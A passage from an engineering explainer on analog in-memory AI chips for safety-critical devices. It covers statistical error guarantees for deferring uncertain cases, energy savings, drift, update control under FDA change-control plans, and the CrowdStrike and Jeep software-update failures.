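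The chip answers if its confidence, the gap between its two highest class scores, reaches the threshold, and otherwise defers to the digital circuit. For the bedside monitor, a similar rule would defer every score within 0.015 of the alarm threshold, including the second patient's. But a stuck cell could still produce a wrong answer with high confidence, so such limits do not replace checks.

The final test gives an upper bound on how often the chip is wrong when it answers. If it answers n cases and makes e errors, the bound U is the solution of

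Σ C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n−k) = 0.05, with the sum running from k = 0 to e,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. In words, if the true error rate were U, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing e or fewer errors. With no errors, U is about 3/n, the rule used earlier for tests without failures.

Yousuf and Lueker-Boden repeated the whole procedure five times. On average, the selected chip answered 70.88 per cent of the 5,000 photographs and got 7.08 per cent of those answers wrong, or about 251 errors in 3,544 answers. The average upper bound was 7.83 per cent and the highest was 8.87 per cent, so all five runs met the target of 10 per cent.

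The researchers set the thresholds for a bound of 8 per cent instead of 10, and this safety margin helped. When they set them for 10 per cent, the chip answered more cases, but only three of the five runs met the target. With a stricter setting of 5 per cent, it answered 58 per cent of cases.

Together, the analog chip and the digital circuit were 81.40 per cent accurate on separate test photographs, the same as the digital network alone. The chip's errors therefore had almost no net effect on the cases it answered, and digital hardware would have given nearly all of the same wrong answers. This is good evidence that the method works, at least in simulation.

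But deferring a case to the digital circuit does not make the answer safe. The analog chip was right on 92.54 per cent of the test photographs it answered, which means the digital circuit was right on only about 55 per cent of the ones it received. The guarantee does not cover the digital circuit's answers. In a hospital, many of these cases should go to a doctor.

The results also depend heavily on the quality of the chips. When Yousuf and Lueker-Boden removed the mildest chip from the group, the share of cases answered fell to 59.27 per cent. It fell to 39.24 per cent without the two mildest chips and to 6.47 per cent with only the three harshest. In that last group, one of the five runs also missed the target.

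### How much energy the method saves

Yousuf and Lueker-Boden report an energy saving of 69 per cent compared with running all six analog chips on every photograph. But few engineers would choose that system, since averaging the six chips gave only 75.32 per cent accuracy, worse than the best chip alone. A more useful comparison is with always using the digital circuit.

The best chip and its controller use 0.825 microjoules (µJ) per photograph, and the digital circuit is assumed to use 4 µJ. On the test photographs, the chip deferred 29.34 per cent of cases, so the average is

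0.825 + 0.2934 × 4 = 2.00 µJ,

or half the energy of always using the digital circuit. The next table repeats the calculation with fewer chips, assuming that the system selects the mildest one left.

| Analog chips available | Cases answered by the chip | Average energy | Compared with always digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 70.88% | 2.00 µJ | 50% less |
| Without the mildest | 59.27% | 2.55 µJ | 36% less |
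| Without the two mildest | 39.24% | 3.46 µJ | 14% less |
| Only the three harshest | 6.47% | 4.87 µJ | 22% more |

With the harshest chips, the system nearly always uses energy on both calculations. The saving also depends on the assumption that the digital circuit uses 4 µJ. If it used less than about 1.2 µJ, always using the digital circuit would take less energy, even compared with the best analog chip. All these figures exclude the early digital layers, so the saving for the whole device would be smaller.

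Average energy use can be misleading for a device with a strict power limit. If a series of difficult inputs made the chip defer every case to the digital circuit, each case would use 4.825 µJ, about 21 per cent more than with the digital circuit alone. A brain implant might face such a series during a seizure, when it most needs to work. Its designers would have to make sure it could run the digital circuit continuously without overheating the tissue. If it could, the analog chip would extend battery life but would not allow a larger model.

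### How long the guarantee lasts

An error limit of 10 per cent is far too high for a braking system or a patient alarm. The same statistics can support a lower limit, but only with a better model and many more tests. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need 30,000 faultless answers. If a chip answered 70.88 per cent of cases, that would take about 42,000 cases with known answers, and the manufacturer would need to repeat the test for each chip.

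The guarantee also assumes that the chip and its inputs stay as they were in the final test. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden say that engineers must recalculate it after conductance drift, a change in temperature or in the type of inputs, or any change to the system's own rules. Their simulations include noise, write errors and stuck cells but not drift over time.

Recalibration is hard to combine with a guarantee based on testing. An analog chip needs recalibration because it drifts, but recalibration changes its scores, so the guarantee from earlier testing no longer applies. A device recalibrated nightly would need a new final test each time. Engineers could avoid the repeated tests by showing in advance that the guarantee holds for every permitted combination of drift and recalibration, but RACE-AIMC does not show this.

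The device could watch for changes more easily by running one in every 100 of the analog chip's cases through the digital circuit as well and comparing the answers. This would add only about 0.03 µJ per case and would not require known answers. If 3,000 comparisons showed no disagreement, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the two disagreed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers.

A monitor that processed one case a second would take about five days to collect these comparisons. It would take longer in practice, because successive readings from one patient are too similar to count as independent tests. The method could therefore reveal slow drift, but a sudden fault could affect many patients' readings before the comparisons exposed it.

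## Which hardware makes updates easier to control

Updates are easier to control on digital hardware because a manufacturer can test a new model once, install exact copies of it and return to the old one if something goes wrong. Installing a new model on an analog chip means rewriting its memory cells, which introduces new errors that someone has to measure on every chip. But digital updates can spread a fault quickly. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike reached millions of devices in little more than an hour. Manufacturers can greatly reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages.

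Kiener and colleagues recommend digital AI for adaptable tasks that need frequent updates, and analog AI for fixed ones. They describe analog programs as fixed to the hardware and often hard to change. That description is too strong for analog in-memory computing, because a chip can rewrite its own cells electrically. Their point about privacy law still applies. If a patient has the right to have their data removed from a model, the manufacturer may have to retrain the model and then rewrite every analog chip that runs it.

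### Updating a digital monitor

Suppose the bedside monitor with two weights raises too many false alarms, and its manufacturer changes the oxygen weight from −0.4 to −0.42. In INT8 format, the stored weight changes from −102 to −107. The manufacturer can control the update in four steps:

1. Run the old and new models on a fixed set of test cases and examine every answer that changed.
2. Calculate a hash, or digest, of the new file and sign it with a secret key. Each monitor checks the signature and rejects a file that someone has damaged or altered.
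3. Send the file to a few monitors, and to the rest only if those work properly.
4. Keep the old file on every monitor, so that it can switch back.

As long as all the monitors follow the same arithmetic rules, the comparison in step 1 applies to each of them. A monitor that switches back will compute exactly the same scores as it did before the update.

A signature proves only who approved a file, so the monitors will accept a bad model if the manufacturer signed it by mistake. Switching back cannot undo a missed alarm, and it works only if the monitor can still start.

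### Rewriting an analog monitor

The manufacturer can send the same signed file to an analog monitor, but the signature then covers only the intended weights. To install the new oxygen weight, the monitor has to raise one cell from 213 to 217 µS. If it misses the target by 1 per cent, or about 2.2 µS, the error is more than half the intended change.

An update to a larger network usually changes most of its weights, so the chip has to rewrite whole arrays. Falcone and colleagues needed about 11 pulses per cell at a coarse setting and 89 at a fine one. If each pulse and check took 10 microseconds, a chip that set one cell at a time would need about 29 seconds for a 512 × 512 array at the coarse setting and 4 minutes at the fine one. A network with 45 million weights would take between 83 minutes and 11 hours. Writing all its arrays at once would cut this to minutes. A hospital could spare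 a monitor for that long, but a brain implant that prevents seizures might need a backup during the update.

Wear depends mainly on how often the device rewrites its cells. Monthly updates for ten years, at 89 pulses each, add up to about 10,700 pulses per cell. Daily rewriting to remove drift would take about 325,000 over the same period. A cell that could withstand 100,000 pulses would easily survive the monthly updates, but daily rewriting would wear it out in about three years. Dong and colleagues cite slow writing and limited endurance as obstacles to retraining on the chip itself, which can rewrite cells far more often than occasional updates do.

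Testing chips is likely to be a bigger burden than rewriting them, because the manufacturer has to recalibrate and retest every chip after each rewrite. Undoing an update requires another rewrite, which restores the old target weights but not the old conductances. A monitor that sounded the alarm for a borderline patient before the update may therefore fail to sound it after the update is undone.

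A chip could avoid this by keeping the old model in a second set of arrays. It would then return to the same physical cells, though they would have drifted in the meantime. Keeping both models doubles the memory needed, which might be practical because analog cells are compact. Dong and colleagues cite a resistive memory chip that holds about eight times as much data per square millimetre as a digital in-memory chip made with the same generation of technology.

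### Updates that break working cases

A new model can be more accurate on average and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Machine-learning researchers call these cases negative flips.

The monitor's new oxygen weight lowers every patient's score a little. The second patient's exact score, from inputs of 0.5 and 0.6, falls from 0.010 to −0.002, so the alarm no longer sounds. Suppose the manufacturer tests the update on 10,000 cases, and the alarm no longer sounds in 90 cases where it used to. Of those alarms, 70 were false and 20 were for patients who needed help. If the old model was right in 9,500 cases, the new one is right in 9,550, so accuracy rises from 95.0 to 95.5 per cent despite the 20 newly missed emergencies.

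On repeatable hardware, a doctor can review all 90 cases and decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The manufacturer may raise the weight by less, or retrain the model with more cases like the 20 that the update broke.

### What noise hides

On the noisy hardware described earlier, 1 per cent of answers, or 100 in 10,000, change between two runs of the same model. If accuracy stays the same, about 50 of these answers change from right to wrong. An update that breaks 0.2 per cent of cases adds another 20 such errors, for a total of about 70.

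An engineer who knows that a count of 50 is normal can test whether 70 is unusually high. Random counts of this kind typically vary by about their square root, here about 7, so a count of 63 or more would occur less than 5 per cent of the time without a harmful update. With the harmful update, the count reaches 63 about 81 per cent of the time. The table compares this with repeatable hardware, on which a single newly wrong answer can reveal a problem.

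| Test cases | Newly wrong answers from noise alone | With an update that breaks 0.2% | Chance of detecting it on noisy hardware | Chance on repeatable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 7 | 17% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 70 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 50,000 | 250 | 350 | over 99% | nearly 100% |

A test with 1,000 cases on repeatable hardware is therefore slightly better than one with 10,000 cases on noisy hardware. Even when the noisy test detects the update's harm, it does not show which 20 of the 70 cases are broken.

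Repeating the test can identify many of them if the noise differs from one reading to the next. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 cases are so close that each run is equally likely to get them right or wrong, and the rest never change between runs. Two runs then disagree on about 100 cases, or 1 per cent. The engineer runs each model five times and looks for cases that the old model always got right and the new one always got wrong. Each close case has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing this pattern by luck, so the 200 together would produce a false result in about one comparison in five. This method takes ten runs of the test set, compared with two on repeatable hardware. Real cases do not divide neatly into random and fixed ones, and updates tend to break close cases, so some would remain doubtful.

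Repetition does not help with write errors. If rewriting the cells changes 1 per cent of answers, each chip will have about 50 newly wrong answers of its own, on top of the 20 from the update. An engineer could compare many chips to find the 20 cases that fail on nearly all of them. But a patient connected to one chip is exposed to all 70 failures, and testing other chips will not show which 50 are specific to that chip.

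### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires medical device manufacturers to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application and, if the FDA approves the plan, can make the changes in it without applying again.

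The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan. In both versions, a plan has three parts:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Possible content for the monitor's update |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the performance they should achieve | New weights that reduce false alarms |
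| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with pass criteria set in advance | A test on 10,000 new cases, with no more than 5 newly missed emergencies |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Fewer false alarms, but a risk of silence for patients near the threshold |

*FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The monitor's update would pass if the protocol required only higher average accuracy, but it would fail if the protocol allowed at most five newly missed emergencies, because the update causes 20.

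It is less clear whether a plan could cover the recalibration of individual analog chips. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the earlier version, agency staff said that a plan should include only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Routine recalibration that returns a chip to its approved performance might not need one, especially if the original application described the procedure and showed that it was safe. The manufacturer would then handle it outside the plan. Manufacturers must still document such changes in their quality records, according to the copy of the earlier text in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024).

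Rewriting a chip with a new model, or fine-tuning the model separately for each chip, is much more likely to need approval. The guidance allows some differences between devices. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should state whether they will make a change uniformly on all devices or vary it to suit clinical circumstances. A plan for analog chips could perhaps do something similar, applying one procedure and one set of pass criteria to every chip but different corrections to each.

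The main difficulty would be chips that fail. Suppose a manufacturer rewrites 10,000 analog monitors and 1 per cent do not meet the criteria afterwards. The FDA lists failure to meet criteria set in advance as an example of deviating from the plan, which generally puts a device in breach of the law. The manufacturer could not simply put the 100 monitors back into use or restore them exactly to their earlier state, so its plan would need to provide for further rewriting and testing, or for replacements. With an INT8 model, the manufacturer would normally discover such a failure in its own laboratory, before any hospital received the update.

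Analog weights also make it harder to separate software from hardware. The 2022 law allows plans for all types of medical device, but the AI guidance covers software functions. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed as a priority final guidance on plans for medical devices in general, which could be more relevant to changes in an analog array. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 again include AI.

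International guidance leaves a similar gap. A forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for these plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. But Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) notes that the principles cover software changes but not other kinds of change.

### A faulty file on eight million computers

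Easy updates can also make a product less safe. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its security software. The file was online for only 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced that February. A definition used by Falcon specified 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed the computer.

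The company had checked the file, but its checking tool also assumed there would be 21 inputs. The company's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the last input. The file contained rules for detecting attacks rather than an AI model, but a manufacturer could make the same kind of mistake with a model file, for example by adding an input that older devices do not supply.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages. According to CrowdStrike (2024), a new version went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions did not apply to the detection files, which the company sent separately and much more often.

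A staged release would have prevented most of the damage. If the file had gone first to 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million, provided that CrowdStrike noticed the problem before the next stage. It almost certainly would have noticed, because the computers crashed soon after receiving the file. The company has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they install them.

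Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99 per cent of the usual number were back online by 29 July, ten days later. A safety-critical device therefore needs a way to return to its old software even when the new software cannot start.

The fault affected so many computers because they all ran the same program, and in this it resembled the shared faults that nuclear regulators guard against. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and had no problems. Because the program behaved the same way on every Windows computer, a test on just one, with a specific value for the 21st input, would have exposed the fault.

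### Cars that lost power

Some faults take longer to appear. On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update for the Uconnect infotainment system to some of its hybrid cars. Some owners then reported losing power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers 24,238 Jeep Wranglers. An update could disrupt communication between the module that connects the car to outside networks and the processor that controls the hybrid system. The processor could then reset without warning while the car was moving. By 14 October, the regulator had received more than 200 complaints, and the manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries.

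Staging would have helped here too, but only if the manufacturer had waited a few days and watched closely. About 1 in 120 of the recalled cars led to a complaint to the regulator within four days. If the manufacturer had first updated 1 per cent of the cars (242), it could have expected about two complaints, which it might have attributed to chance. With 5 per cent (1,212), it could have expected about ten. Automatic reports of unexpected resets would have been a much better warning than complaints.

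The connection that spread the fault also allowed a quick response. By 17 October, the manufacturer had stopped the loss of power by changing its own systems. Rolling back the update also worked, according to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes*. RecallCheck's *Vehicle Safety Recalls* lists the permanent remedy as new software for the communication module, installed by dealers.

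Staged release is less effective at catching wrong decisions than crashes. Suppose the bedside monitor's manufacturer first sends an update to 100 monitors, which see 500 patients in a week. If the update silenced a needed alarm for 0.2 per cent of patients, it would affect one patient, and the staff might never realise that the old model would have sounded the alarm. Running the old model alongside the new one and reporting every disagreement would reveal the problem much sooner. This needs only some extra computing on digital hardware, but an analog monitor would need a second set of arrays.

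Neither case is a good argument for analog chips. Both faults were in ordinary software, which analog devices also need. Having to rewrite and test every analog chip would slow the spread of a bad model, but a manufacturer using digital chips can also choose to release a model slowly. A manufacturer using analog chips would be slow even when it urgently needed to correct a dangerous fault.

### Updating only the digital part

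Engineers can update an analog device without rewriting its analog weights by changing a small digital correction. For the monitor, the array would keep its weights of 0.5 and −0.4, and a digital circuit would subtract 0.02 times the oxygen input. The second patient's exact score would then be 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002, the same as with the new weight. The manufacturer can sign the correction, copy it exactly and remove it without wearing out any cells or adding new write errors.

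For larger networks, engineers can use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to adapt a model without changing its original weights. It adds a correction to each layer:

y = Wx + B(Ax),

where W stays fixed, and A and B are narrow tables of new weights. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights. In the smallest version of LoRA, A and B have 512 each, so an update changes only 1,024 numbers.

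VeRA+, the digital drift correction that Dong and colleagues developed, is related to LoRA but more compact. They compared VeRA+, LoRA and an intermediate method called VeRA on a small image classifier, with 11 sets of corrections for different ages.

| Method | Extra parameters | Extra operations | Storage | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 47.0% | 11.5% | 66.52 KB | 26.9% |
| VeRA | 11.9% | 12.5% | 16.50 KB | 27.3% |
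| VeRA+ | 3.5% | 1.9% | 5.15 KB | 4.5% |

All three kept the classifier's accuracy within about 3 per cent of its original value after ten simulated years. A digital correction can therefore be small enough to preserve most of the energy saving. But VeRA+ restores the original model's behaviour, which is easier than teaching it something new. With so few adjustable numbers, it could probably make modest changes, such as adapting a monitor to a new sensor, but not replace the whole model.

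This approach also makes updates easier to test. If an update changes only a digital final layer, an engineer can run the analog part once for each test case, record its outputs, and feed them to both the old and new final layers. Both versions then receive the same noise, so any difference in their answers comes from the update. An update that breaks 20 cases in 10,000 would produce 20 newly wrong answers, instead of 70 with separate runs. If the update also corrects earlier layers, it changes the inputs to later arrays, so the engineer has to run those arrays separately for each version, with fresh read noise each time.

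The comparison still applies only to the chip that produced the records. Another chip sends slightly different numbers to the final layer, so the same update could introduce errors in different cases. The manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison on each chip, or show that the update is safe for every deviation within tolerance.
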